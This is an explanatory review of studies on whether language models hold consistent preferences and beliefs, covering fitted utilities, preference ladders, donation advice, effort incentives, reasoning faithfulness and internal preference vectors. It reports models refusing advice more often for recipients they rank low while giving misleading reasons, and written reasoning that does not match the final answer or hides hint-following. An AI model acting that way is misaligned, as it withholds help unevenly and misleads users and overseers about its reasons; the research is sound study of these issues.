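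The utilities carried over less well to open-ended questions. In one, the model could save only one painting from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time, so the utilities carried over partly to the new format but failed to predict many of the answers.

### Ten American lives for one Japanese life?

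The best-known result in *Utility Engineering* is an exchange rate. According to the fitted utilities, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. To calculate such rates, the researchers fitted a curve of the form

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

to the utility of saving N people from each country, then found the numbers at which two curves had equal utility.

A rate of ten to one can come from an extreme bias, or from a milder one when utility depends only weakly on the number of lives. Suppose a is 0.2 for both countries and b is 0.46 higher for Japan. Since 0.2 × ln(10) is 0.46, ten American lives have the same utility as one Japanese life. But with the variances from the kayak example, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 68% of the time. This fairly mild preference produces a large ratio because utility rises so little between one life and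 ten.

GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly. The exchange rate therefore doesn't predict how the model will answer questions about itself. Without further evidence, it doesn't predict how the model would treat patients of different nationalities either.

### Seven versions of the same event

A utility function fitted to a fixed list of outcomes is weak evidence of how a model will judge outcomes that aren't on the list. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by changing the outcomes. A model that prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B.

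They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, producing seven-step "ladders". A ladder about a recession, for instance, might run from a deep depression at step 1 to a brief slowdown at step 7. They then used GPT-5.5 to check whether the steps were in a clear order, and kept 100 of 146 ladders.

One of these checks, on whether each step changed only the intended property, was much weaker than the others. Only nine ladders clearly passed, and the researchers counted another 115 as acceptable although their results were inconclusive. However, the models they went on to test generally agreed with the order of the steps, preferring the better of two steps on the same ladder about 97% of the time on average.

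The main experiment compared each step with the same 30 outside statements, 20 times per statement (ten in each order), for a total of 420,000 answers from each model. For each ladder and outside statement, the results form a seven-point curve showing how often the model chose each step over the statement. A model that prefers each step to the one below should choose higher steps at least as often as lower ones, so the curve should never fall. On average, only 59.5% of the curves met this condition.

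The table below shows the six models that the researchers tested both with and without a reasoning mode. It gives the share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend under the Jonckheere-Terpstra test.

| Model | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Significant rise, reasoning off | Significant rise, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
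| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

For five of the six models, reasoning increased the share of curves that never fell, in line with its effect on axiom compliance in Tak and colleagues' study. The increase was large for the three GPT-5.4 models and small for Opus and Nemotron, while the share decreased for GLM-4.5.

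Larger models didn't reliably do better. GPT-5.4 mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both settings, and the much older Llama 3.1 8B reached 60.0%, slightly more than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, training a small model on a larger one's output, might make models more consistent, but they didn't test this. The trend Mazeika and colleagues found could still be real, because they included much smaller models, some with only half a billion parameters. Growth from that size to 70 billion parameters may matter a lot for consistency even if later growth doesn't.

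### A flat line gets full marks

A model can meet the condition that a curve must never fall even if its answers don't depend on the ladders. A model that answers "A" to every question gets a perfect score, because all its curves are flat at 50%. A model that chooses each answer by a fair coin toss also gives answers unrelated to the ladders, but its curves go up and down, and only about 0.2% of them would pass.

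A curve can also fail because of a single answer. Suppose a model chooses step 1 in 1 of 20 trials and step 7 in 19 of 20. If it chooses step 4 ten times and step 5 nine times, the curve fails, although it rises from 5% to 95% overall.

A consistent model can produce a flat curve. If the outside statement describes an asteroid devastating the Earth, even the deepest depression is better, and a consistent model will choose the depression every time. Such comparisons make the test easier to pass without adding information, as do shopping budgets that never cross. The informative statements are those a model ranks between the bottom and the top of the ladder.

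In the trend test, 77.2% of curves rose significantly on average, so the models usually responded to the steps. But across the 16 configurations that Ajayi and colleagues tested, those with more curves that rose significantly tended to have fewer that never fell (rank correlation about −0.58). With reasoning on, 80.1% of Opus's curves never fell but only 58.0% rose significantly, so at least 22% passed without a detectable rise. For GPT-5.4 nano without reasoning, at least 61% of curves rose significantly but still failed because they dipped somewhere.

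Reasoning also reduced the share of significant rises for all six models in the table. Part of its apparent benefit may therefore come from firmer choices, where the model picks the same side at every step, rather than from a better grasp of the ladder. A model that chooses this way can still distinguish the steps. Opus put steps of the same ladder in the right order 98% of the time, so its preferences about many of the outside statements were probably too strong for a change of step to alter its choice.

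The base version of GLM-4.5 gave the strangest result. Only 10.1% of its curves never fell, but 87.4% had a significant trend, and a curve that moved in only one direction could explain 96% of the variation in its answers. An appendix to *Incoherent Values?* suggests that this model's preferences ran the wrong way, from the better steps to the worse. But that doesn't fit the appendix's description of the trend test, which counts only rises. A simpler explanation is that the researchers read this model's probabilities directly instead of counting its answers, so exact ties would be rare and even a tiny decrease would count as a fall.

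Even a large fall in how often a model chooses a step can come from a small difference in scores. The researchers set the temperature to zero for all the models that gave written answers, so each model nearly always gave its highest-scoring answer. If step 4 scores barely above the outside statement and step 5 barely below it, the model may choose step 4 in all 20 trials and step 5 in none. The appendix defines two checks that would help separate chance dips from clear reversals, but the paper's tables don't include results for either.

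### Can both studies be right?

The cycle rate below 1% is a share of triples, while the failure rate of about 40% is a share of curves. A triple is a cycle if, for example, a model prefers step 5 of a ladder to step 4, step 4 to an outside statement, and the outside statement to step 5. Each curve covers 21 such triples, one for every pair of steps, and a single reversal makes the curve fail. If 1% of the triples were cycles, as many as 21% of the curves could contain one. Opus 4.6 with reasoning failed on 20% of its curves, which is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' figure for the largest models.

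Most other models failed more often than that. Some of their dips were probably too small to reverse a majority, so they produced no cycle. The ladders are also harder than a random list of outcomes, because two neighbouring versions of a recession differ much less than a kayak and an asteroid.

Models failed more often on some subjects than others. Without reasoning, they averaged 68% on ladders about life and species but 40% on religion and 38% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that people disagree more about religion and freedom, and that models have absorbed the contradictions from their training texts. The evidence is thin, since the test had only three ladders about personal freedom and one about religion.

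Elicited preferences carry over only approximately to altered options. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to 80% of the comparisons and predicted the rest. Knowing an option's step on its ladder improved the predictions significantly for about 95% of the ladders. A company can therefore expect a reliable answer about whether its assistant prefers a mild recession to a deep one. But if it asks exactly how bad a recession must be before the assistant would prefer higher unemployment benefits and higher taxes, the answer may change with small details of the description.

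### From a ranking to advice

The behaviour described so far consists of models' answers when asked what they prefer. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether these preferences also affect the help users receive. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, studied five leading models, which they don't name. They chose 72 possible recipients of donations and asked each model which recipient in each pair had the more positive impact on the world. In separate conversations, a simulated user who had won $1,000 in a lottery asked the model which of two recipients to give it to.

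The rankings from the two sets of answers were almost identical, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. When dividing a user's $100,000 among 36 recipients, the models gave more to those they ranked higher, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.91. The rankings were almost uncorrelated with alphabetical order, so the models weren't behaving like the program that picks holiday destinations by name.

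The ranking carries over to a new request, which matters to users because they get advice based on a ranking they haven't seen. But the two questions are very close in meaning. Anyone who believes that one organisation does more good than another will recommend giving money to the better one, so a charity evaluator who didn't care where the money went would show the same correlation.

The refusals are more revealing, because the researchers hadn't asked the models which recipients they would rather not discuss. The models often declined to choose between two recipients, and the software repeated the question up to 100 times when they did. All five models needed more attempts when a recipient ranked low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. Three of the models also gave different reasons for refusing, calling the donation a personal decision in 96% to 99% of refusals to advise on the highest-ranked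 recipients but only 51% to 61% for the lowest-ranked.

A user who asks about an organisation that the model ranks low is thus less likely to get an answer, and may not learn why. It's harder to say why the models refuse, because two explanations predict the same refusals. The models may be avoiding causes they dislike, or their training may have taught them to be careful about recommending organisations with a poor reputation.

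Slama and colleagues also tested whether the models' preferences among recipients affected the quality of their work. The simulated user now asked for help with a reading-comprehension question and promised to donate the prize to a particular recipient if the answer was right. Two models were more accurate when the money would go to recipients they ranked highly, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. The differences were tiny. One of the first two models was 88.9% accurate for the recipients it ranked lowest and 89.5% accurate for those it ranked highest.

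The researchers found no effect on longer tasks, in which the models could search the web and run code. They compared only each model's five favourite and five least favourite recipients, so they could easily have missed a small effect.

### Paying a model with what it prefers

Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman designed a more sensitive test of effort for *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first elicited utilities from seven recent models in four areas. Three involved saving various numbers of people from particular countries, people of particular religions, or animals, and the fourth involved government policies. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiment, the rankings were mostly sensible. For example, the models ranked saving more lives above saving fewer, and elephants above cockroaches. But they also ranked people from sub-Saharan Africa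 far above people from western Europe.

The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, which were between new pairs from the same list. Some of these predictions were easy, because most models would rather save 1,000 people than one. But the utilities still predicted 92.1% of the choices between policies, which had no such numbers to compare.

Next, the models wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and English translations of Chinese passages. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The two versions of the prompt differed only in that outcome, which came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and the bottom third in the other. Three other language models then judged which of the two pieces was better, without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

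If the preferred outcomes worked as incentives, the pieces written for them should have won more often. They won 51.2% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit.

Zhou and Ackerman changed other parts of the prompt and ruled out two explanations for this result: that the judges can't recognise better work, and that the models can't produce it on demand.

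| First prompt | Second prompt | Share of decided comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Outcome the model ranks high | Help for a children's hospital | 48.6% |
| Appeal for maximum effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

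The appeal for effort improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations. It also lengthened essays by 17 words on average and failure reports by 66, a change that doesn't depend on a judge's taste. A preferred outcome added only 0.3 and 1.6 words, respectively. Adding the appeal to the children's hospital prompt easily improved the work, so the models weren't already doing their best when the preferred outcomes failed to improve it.

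Zhou and Ackerman repeated the essay test with reasoning turned on, in case the models needed time to consider what was at stake, and again found no effect. Smaller checks on mathematics, programming and image generation showed no reliable effect either. On one set of programming problems, models solved 57.7% when a preferred outcome was at stake, 59.5% when a less preferred one was, and 57.3% when there was none.

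### What the missing incentive leaves open

The result limits how large an effect could be, at least for these models and tasks. The judges declared a tie in 54% of the 8,400 comparisons. Across all comparisons, including ties, the preferred outcome won roughly 24% of the time and the less preferred one 22%. An effect consistent with that difference would be too small to matter to someone who wants an essay.

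A larger effect might still exist for outcomes further apart in utility. Overall, the win rate didn't rise reliably with the gap in utility between the two outcomes. But when Zhou and Ackerman divided the comparisons into ten groups by gap size, the group with the largest gaps had the highest win rate, 57.3%. If that group contained about 390 decided comparisons, chance would produce a result that far from 50% in about one in 250 groups, or about one in 25 sets of ten groups. This is weak evidence, but it would justify another test with more extreme outcomes.

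The harmful outcomes are further evidence that the promised outcome can affect quality in some cases, since they made the work worse even though the prompt didn't ask for less effort. The researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and didn't elicit utilities for them. These causes may have ranked far below anything in the main experiment, in which case a strong enough preference does affect effort. Or training to refuse harmful requests may also produce low-effort work when a model doesn't refuse outright. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by eliciting utilities for the harmful causes, then testing outcomes that rank equally low but that no developer trains against.

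The appeal for effort is also a limited comparison, because it is an instruction and developers train models to follow instructions. Its effect shows that the models can write better and that the judges can detect the improvement, but not that any reward would motivate the models. The main prompt also told the models to concentrate entirely on the task and not to mention the sponsor. A model that had learned to ignore irrelevant text, or that treated the competition as fictional, would produce the same null result whatever its preferences.

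People don't always work harder for outcomes they prefer, either. A good translator does careful work even for clients she dislikes, which doesn't mean she has no preferences. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may similarly make them do their best whoever benefits. If so, the preferences could show up where that training is weaker or where it isn't clear what being helpful requires. Alternatively, they suggest that the rankings reflect associations learned from text, which determine answers to questions about value but have little influence on anything else.

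An economist who counts any pattern of choice as a preference would conclude from the experiment only that the models' preferences about whom to save don't extend to essay-writing. A philosopher who expects a preference to explain behaviour more widely would take the result as evidence against the models having such preferences. Zhou and Ackerman favour a reading closer to the philosopher's. They conclude that elicitation isn't finding desires of the kind that motivate animals, so a disturbing ranking is not necessarily a safety problem.

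Either way, the biased rankings still matter wherever a system is used to choose or advise. If a hospital used one of these models to decide which patients to treat first, the task would be very similar to the original question, and the donation study suggests that the model's answers would follow the ranking. The hospital could be fairly confident, though, that the model would translate every patient's records equally well.

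Writing a single piece of text also gives a model few chances to show effort. An agent that works on a task for hours can stop early, check its work less often or give up after an error. In one experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), models did such a task, with a donation at the end, and how long they persisted depended on who would receive the money. This looks like the long-distance transfer that the other two studies failed to find, and persistence could well change even where the quality of a short text doesn't. To connect persistence to a model's elicited utilities, researchers would need to rank many recipients in advance, as Slama and colleagues did, and check that persistence follows the whole ranking, since the model might have other reasons to treat a few recipients differently.

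## Does consistent choice show how a system reasons?

A model's ranking of charities can predict its advice to donors without showing how the model produced the ranking or the advice. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't show how the model reasoned either, because a chooser can behave as if it maximised expected utility without calculating a utility.

### Three rules that all pass

Two of the gamble sets that Song and colleagues gave the Llama models illustrate the problem. Both have the same chances of winning, but the prizes shrink much faster in Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober's set than in Tversky's.

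| Chance of winning | Tversky's prize | Average payout | Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober's prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 | $31.99 | $9.33 |
| 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 | $27.03 | $9.01 |
| 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 | $22.89 | $8.58 |
| 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 | $19.32 | $8.05 |
| 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 | $16.19 | $7.42 |

Suppose one program always picks the gamble with the higher chance of winning, another the one with the higher average payout, and a third the one with the larger prize. In Tversky's set of gambles, the first two programs make the same choice in all ten pairs, because the average payout rises with the chance of winning. The third makes the opposite choice every time. All three programs are transitive because each ranks the gambles by a single number.

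Expected utility also fits all three programs. Let winning nothing have a utility of 0. If every prize has a utility of 1, a gamble's expected utility is its chance of winning, which matches the chance program. If utility equals dollars, expected utility is the average payout, which matches the payout program. If utility is the cube of the dollars, expected utility falls steadily from 36.5 for the $5.00 gamble to 29.3 for the $4.00 one, which matches the prize program. Only the payout program multiplies a chance by a prize, but a tester who saw only these choices would find a utility function for each program.

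In the other set, the average payout falls as the chance of winning rises. The payout program now prefers the $31.99 gamble, as the prize program does, while the chance program still prefers the 11/24 chance of $16.19. A tester who used both sets could tell the three programs apart.

Even if a model gave the same answers as the chance program, the tester still couldn't be sure that it looks only at chances. A cautious chooser whose utility is the square root of the dollars would give those answers in both sets too. A more extreme question would distinguish the two, such as a choice between a 7/24 chance of $100 and an 11/24 chance of $1, where only the chance program would choose the $1 option. Each new question can eliminate some rules, but many others will still fit the answers.

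Song and colleagues don't try to identify the rule their models followed, since they "need not suppose that AI models 'reason' as humans do."

Different preferences can fit the same answers too. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) study an assistant that may misinterpret the list of options before it picks its favourite. Suppose a user likes Thai restaurants best, then Italian, then Mexican. An assistant that prefers Thai to Italian and overlooks Mexican restaurants will agree with the user on every list that includes at least two of these cuisines. It could still rank Mexican first, in which case its advice would change once it stopped overlooking Mexican restaurants. Kops and Tsakas prove that matching recommendations don't guarantee matching preferences unless the assistant's misinterpretations meet fairly strict conditions.

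### Does the process matter if the choices are right?

Many economists accept a theory that predicts choices even if it doesn't describe how people make them. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that an expert billiard player shoots as if he knew the equations of motion, and that a theory that assumes he knows them is good if it predicts his shots. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer later argued that evidence about the brain can't refute an economic model, because such models don't describe the brain. On this view, a utility function is a good model of an AI adviser if it predicts the adviser's recommendations.

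But predicting a system's choices can require knowing how it makes them. Someone who had seen the chance program choose only among Tversky's gambles might reasonably conclude that it maximises average payout. Their predictions would be correct until the program turned down a good chance of $100 for a slightly better chance of $1. An investor who lets a model manage savings would want to know about such a rule before the model made a choice like that.

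In 2006, the behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik distinguished three standards of rationality, and Veit adopts his distinction. According to Kacelnik, philosophers and psychologists focus on process, and call someone rational for forming beliefs in response to good reasons. Economists focus on outcomes, and ask whether actions are consistent and maximise expected utility. Biologists ask whether behaviour maximises reproductive success. Veit notes that this division is a little too neat, because philosophers and psychologists also care about actions.

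Sensible behavior can look inconsistent. *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?* describes animals that sometimes accept less food than they could get in order to find out whether their surroundings have changed, which can make their choices look intransitive. A film recommender that occasionally suggested something unfamiliar to learn a user's taste could fail a transitivity test for the same reason.

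### A table with every answer in it

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues that no amount of good behaviour is enough for intelligence. Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour of typing. Whenever the examiner types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and types what comes next. It would answer as well as an intelligent person just by looking up replies.

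Block doesn't require an intelligent machine to think as people do. He also imagines Martians who behave like us but have a very different psychology, and he says it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. So a language model's differences from a brain don't show that it can't reason.

Nobody could build Block's machine, because an hour of typing allows far too many possible conversations to store. But a table for an axiom test is feasible. If chances are whole percentages and prizes are whole dollars up to $1,000, there are 100,000 simple gambles and about five billion pairs. At one bit per answer, the table would take 625 megabytes, which fits on a phone. If whoever compiled it had ranked the gambles beforehand and filled in the answers from that ranking, it would pass any transitivity test built from those gambles.

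Functionalists, who define mental states by their causes and effects, can agree that a lookup table doesn't reason and still treat behaviour as evidence of internal processes. A real model has limited memory, so if it gives good answers to many more questions than it could have stored, it must be working some of them out. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, goes further and argues that the lookup table's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows its lack of intelligence.

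The functionalist reply works well against tables but less well against simple rules such as the chance program, which handles any number of new gambles with almost no memory. To find out whether a model does something more sophisticated, testers need varied questions that simple rules get wrong, or some other kind of evidence.

### Goal, procedure and machinery

In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) sort such evidence using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels: computational (the goal), algorithmic (the procedure) and implementation (the machinery).

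| Level | Question | Evidence about a model choosing gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What problem is it solving, and what would an ideal solution be? | Whether its choices satisfy the axioms |
| Procedure | What steps does it take? | Which gambles it gets wrong, and which details change its choice |
| Machinery | What in the network carries out those steps? | Its internal activity, and what happens when researchers alter it |

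Marr's own example was a cash register. Arithmetic requires the total to be the same whatever order the cashier enters the items in, however the register works inside. Ku and colleagues treat the axioms of decision theory and probability in the same way, as descriptions of an ideal solution. A model that violates an axiom has departed from the ideal, but finding out why usually requires evidence about its procedure or machinery.

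Patterns of error often show something about how a system reached its answers. When researchers asked GPT-4, now an old model, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29. A model that counted one letter at a time would do about equally well on both. Ku and colleagues attribute the difference to training on text prediction, since 30 appears more often in writing than 29. A tester who had used only lists of 30 letters would have concluded that GPT-4 could count.

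The levels aren't perfectly separate. Ku and colleagues acknowledge that procedure and machinery are harder to tell apart in neural networks, because nobody wrote the procedure down before the network learned it.

### One estimate behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, based an experiment on the functionalist idea. If a model has something like a belief, a single number should predict its answers to many different questions. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of Werewolf, and social science experiments with unknown results. They asked 16 questions about each case, three about how likely something was and 13 that required a decision.

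Many of the decisions were the same problem in different forms. The prompt might tell the model to act if the probability was above 20%, that missing a case was four times as bad as a false alarm, or that it could risk one point to win four. These are equivalent for anyone who maximises the average result, so a model that puts the probability at 25% should act each time. It shouldn't act if the threshold is a third, or if the odds are two to one, which is equivalent.

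The researchers inferred one number for each case from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the outcomes of two cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second hidden number didn't help. Weaker models were harder to predict, and often wanted a higher probability before acting when the question took the form of a bet. (A person who dislikes losing bets might do the same, so this isn't necessarily a mistake.)

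A model that used an unrelated trick for each type of question couldn't produce this result, so the result is much more informative than a pass on a single axiom. But it doesn't show how the model makes its choices. A hospital's risk calculator could estimate the probability from a patient's age and blood pressure and compare it with the threshold. That one number would predict all of its decisions, but few people would say the calculator reasoned about the patient.

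Whether the calculator has a belief depends on what counts as a belief. Smolin and Wilder cite an interpretationist view from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent predicts its actions well enough. Veit favours a related idea, Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", as a way of connecting the different standards of rationality. Smolin and Wilder don't take a side, and accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

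### When decisions contain more than the stated probability

A model's report of its own belief can be incomplete even when its decisions are good. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease. In separate conversations, it diagnoses the disease in 40 of the patients and not in the other 60. If the stated probability reflected all the information used in the diagnoses, about 30% of each group should turn out to be ill. If instead half of the diagnosed patients and only a sixth of the others are ill, the diagnoses reflect something that the stated probability left out.

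Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, ran this check on heart disease, diabetes, and children with fever or unexplained crying. They tested GPT-5 (with high and minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. A model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions contained information about who was ill that the stated probabilities didn't.

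Adding the model's decision to the stated probability often improved predictions of who was ill only slightly. It reduced the error by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the other models. The reduction was larger for heart disease, at 10% to 22%.

A model that chose its probabilities and decisions at random would pass this check, because its decisions would contain no information. Yamin and colleagues therefore also tested whether decisions shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly didn't in one, Llama's decisions about fever. The researchers proved that a model that passes both tests behaves like some approximately rational agent that believes what it reports. They don't claim that the model has that belief, since a skilled enough liar could also pass.

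These failures are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's success in predicting answers from one number. (Wilder worked on both studies.) A model might treat one patient as having a 26% risk and another as having 34%, but report 30% for both. A single underlying estimate would then determine all the model's answers about each patient, and its decisions would still contain more information than the rounded report. Smolin and Wilder allow for this by treating every answer, including the stated probability, as a noisy sign of the model's belief. For the best models, the stated probability alone provided over 90% of the predictive power of all the answers together.

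Yamin and colleagues also checked whether, for example, a patient's overall probability of disease equalled the weighted average of the probabilities when some further fact was true and when it was false. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one. A Dutch book test alone therefore can't show whether a model's probabilities are related to its choices.

### Written reasoning with a different answer at the end

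Testers should be cautious about treating the steps a model writes out in reasoning mode as direct evidence of its procedure. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen3 8B was asked whether it preferred $20 (option A) or $30 (option B). The model wrote that an AI has no preferences and can't receive money, considered several times whether the user wanted it to pick the larger sum, and concluded that it should respond with "Indifferent", but then answered "B".

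The model's answer suggests a sensible preference for more money, but its reasoning suggests indifference. Random sampling can't explain the mismatch, because this study didn't use it.

In a subtler example, the same model had to choose between $105 tomorrow and $100 today. It calculated that $100 would grow to $100.05 overnight at a realistic interest rate, which makes waiting the better choice. It then went back and forth for several more paragraphs and answered "Indifferent". That answer matches the end of the reasoning but doesn't reflect its most useful calculation. Two examples can't show how often such problems occur, but they show that a tester can't assume the answer follows from the written reasoning.

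Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) breaks this into three requirements. The reasoning must determine the answer, it must include everything in the prompt that affects the answer, and the model must use the reasoning. A model can violate these requirements by going directly from the prompt to the answer. Qwen3 may have done so when choosing between the $20 and the $30, since picking the larger number takes no reasoning.

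A common test adds a hint to the prompt, such as a suggestion that a particular answer is correct. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews studies in which models often followed the hint without mentioning it. It also cites 2026 work on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. People sometimes do something similar, explaining a choice with beliefs and desires they attribute to themselves only afterwards.

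The same review cites two 2025 studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. This gives testers a reason to prefer gambles with awkward numbers, since a model may need to write out its work to calculate 7/24 of $31.99 but not to compare $20 with $30. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports evidence that a model's private reasoning may be more faithful than the explanation it shows to users, although unfaithful reasoning also occurs in ordinary use, without planted hints.

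Smolin and Wilder's study also contains evidence that the reasoning text affects the answer. They had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a case's probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Since the model and the case hadn't changed, the text must have influenced the answer. That satisfies only part of the definition of faithfulness, because a text can influence an answer and still omit other influences on it.

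A tester can use the gambles to check a model's stated reason for a choice. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models to be self-consistent, describes a test that changes the factor given as decisive in the model's reasoning to see whether the answer changes accordingly. Suppose a model picks an 11/24 chance of $4.00 over a 7/24 chance of $5.00 and gives the higher average payout as its reason. The tester can raise the prizes to $16.19 and $31.99, which reverses the order of the average payouts. If the model still picks the 11/24 chance, its stated reason was at best incomplete.

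### Looking inside the model

Researchers can avoid relying on a model's own account by examining its internal activity. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, with models navigating simple grid worlds described in text. The models' internal activity was often a more reliable source of information about the situation and the value of each action than their behaviour was. A model can therefore choose badly or inconsistently even when it has the information it needs. As the models reasoned, their preferences became firmer around the point where they committed to an action, but individual changes in belief didn't consistently explain the changes in preference.

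In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 27B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 122B choose between pairs of tasks, including mathematics, programming and fiction. They fitted a utility to each task using Mazeika and colleagues' method, then searched for a weighted sum of the numbers in each network's internal activity that would predict these utilities. They call the weights a preference vector. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

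The correlation could be high just because the vector detects a task's topic, if the model chooses some topics more often than others. But the predictions were nearly as good on topics that the researchers had left out of the fitting, and better than predictions based on a separate program's summary of the text. The vector normally gave harmful tasks lower scores than harmless ones, but this order reversed when the researchers told Gemma to play an evil character. The order didn't reverse for scores based only on the text.

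Correlations can't show that the model uses the signal, so Gilg and colleagues altered it. They added the preference vector to Gemma's internal activity for one task and subtracted it for the other. The share of answers in which Gemma chose a task rose from about 1% with the strongest push against it to about 99% with the strongest push in its favour. Pushing in a random direction had no effect. The vector also controlled the choices of the other characters Gemma played, though the researchers had found it without any character in the prompt.

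This is much better evidence of a mechanism than any set of choices could be. Gemma seems to have an internal signal for how favourable an option is, and its choices depend on that signal. The program that picks holiday destinations by name has no such signal. If a signal like this gives each option a single score, always choosing the highest-scoring option produces transitive choices.

It is less clear that the signal represents liking. In both models, the vector also separated true statements from false ones. Gilg and colleagues see this as a sign that the vector applies beyond choices between tasks. But it could also mean that the signal tracks whether an answer is a good one for an assistant to give, which would include choosing suitable tasks and telling the truth. The reversal with the evil character fits either reading, if a good answer is one that suits the character.

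Philosophers have proposed standards for this sort of judgement. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider both internal representations and dispositions to act. According to *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, an internal state counts as a belief if it is generally accurate, fits together with the system's other beliefs, appears across different subjects and helps to produce behaviour. A preference can't be accurate or inaccurate, but the other conditions still apply. The preference vector does well on the last two conditions, and axiom tests can help assess whether preferences fit together.

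None of this shows that Gemma calculates expected utility, because the tasks it chose between weren't gambles. A similar experiment with gambles could test for that. If a model averages the utilities of the possible prizes, the signal for an even chance of $30 or $10 should be halfway between its levels for a sure $30 and a sure $10. If the model uses only the larger prize's utility, the signal should be as high as for a sure $30. The researchers could then alter the signal to test whether the model's choice depends on it.

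## What is computational rationality, and do axiom tests measure it?

Computational rationality is the study of which decisions are best once we include the time and computation needed to make them. For example, a system that is short of time may do better to skip averaging the utilities of every possible prize. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms don't take time or computation into account, so they apply in the same way to a choice that took a millisecond and one that took a month.

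### From "good enough" to the best program

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon pointed out that people have too little time, memory and information to maximise expected utility. He suggested that they "satisfice" instead, setting a standard and taking the first option that meets it. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, describe someone who wants to win at least $5 and can choose among seven gambles. The second gamble always pays between $5.50 and $9.75, so this person takes it without looking at the remaining five.

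Satisficing describes a lot of human behaviour, but it leaves open how high the standard should be. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, wanted a definition of rationality that a real machine could meet and that a designer would want it to meet. They compare four candidates, which a chess program can illustrate:

- Perfect rationality: the program always makes the best move for the information it has, without delay. No real machine can do this in a game as complicated as chess.
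- Calculative rationality: the program eventually finds the move that was best when it started thinking, which may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.
- Metalevel rationality: for every move, the program finds the best combination of calculations to run and move to make. But working out which calculations to run also takes time, and it can be harder than finding a good move.
- Bounded optimality: the program gets the best results, on average, of all the programs that this particular computer can run.

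To state bounded optimality exactly, let M be a machine, L the set of programs it can run, and p(E) the probability that it will face environment E. V(l, M, E) is the value of everything that happens when M runs program l in E, including the consequences of acting too late. The bounded-optimal program is

l* = argmax Σ p(E) V(l, M, E)

where the sum runs over all the environments and argmax picks the program in L with the highest sum. Some program always meets this standard, because a machine's memory is finite. A computer with eight megabytes can hold about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. At least one of them has the best expected results in tournament chess, though nobody knows which.

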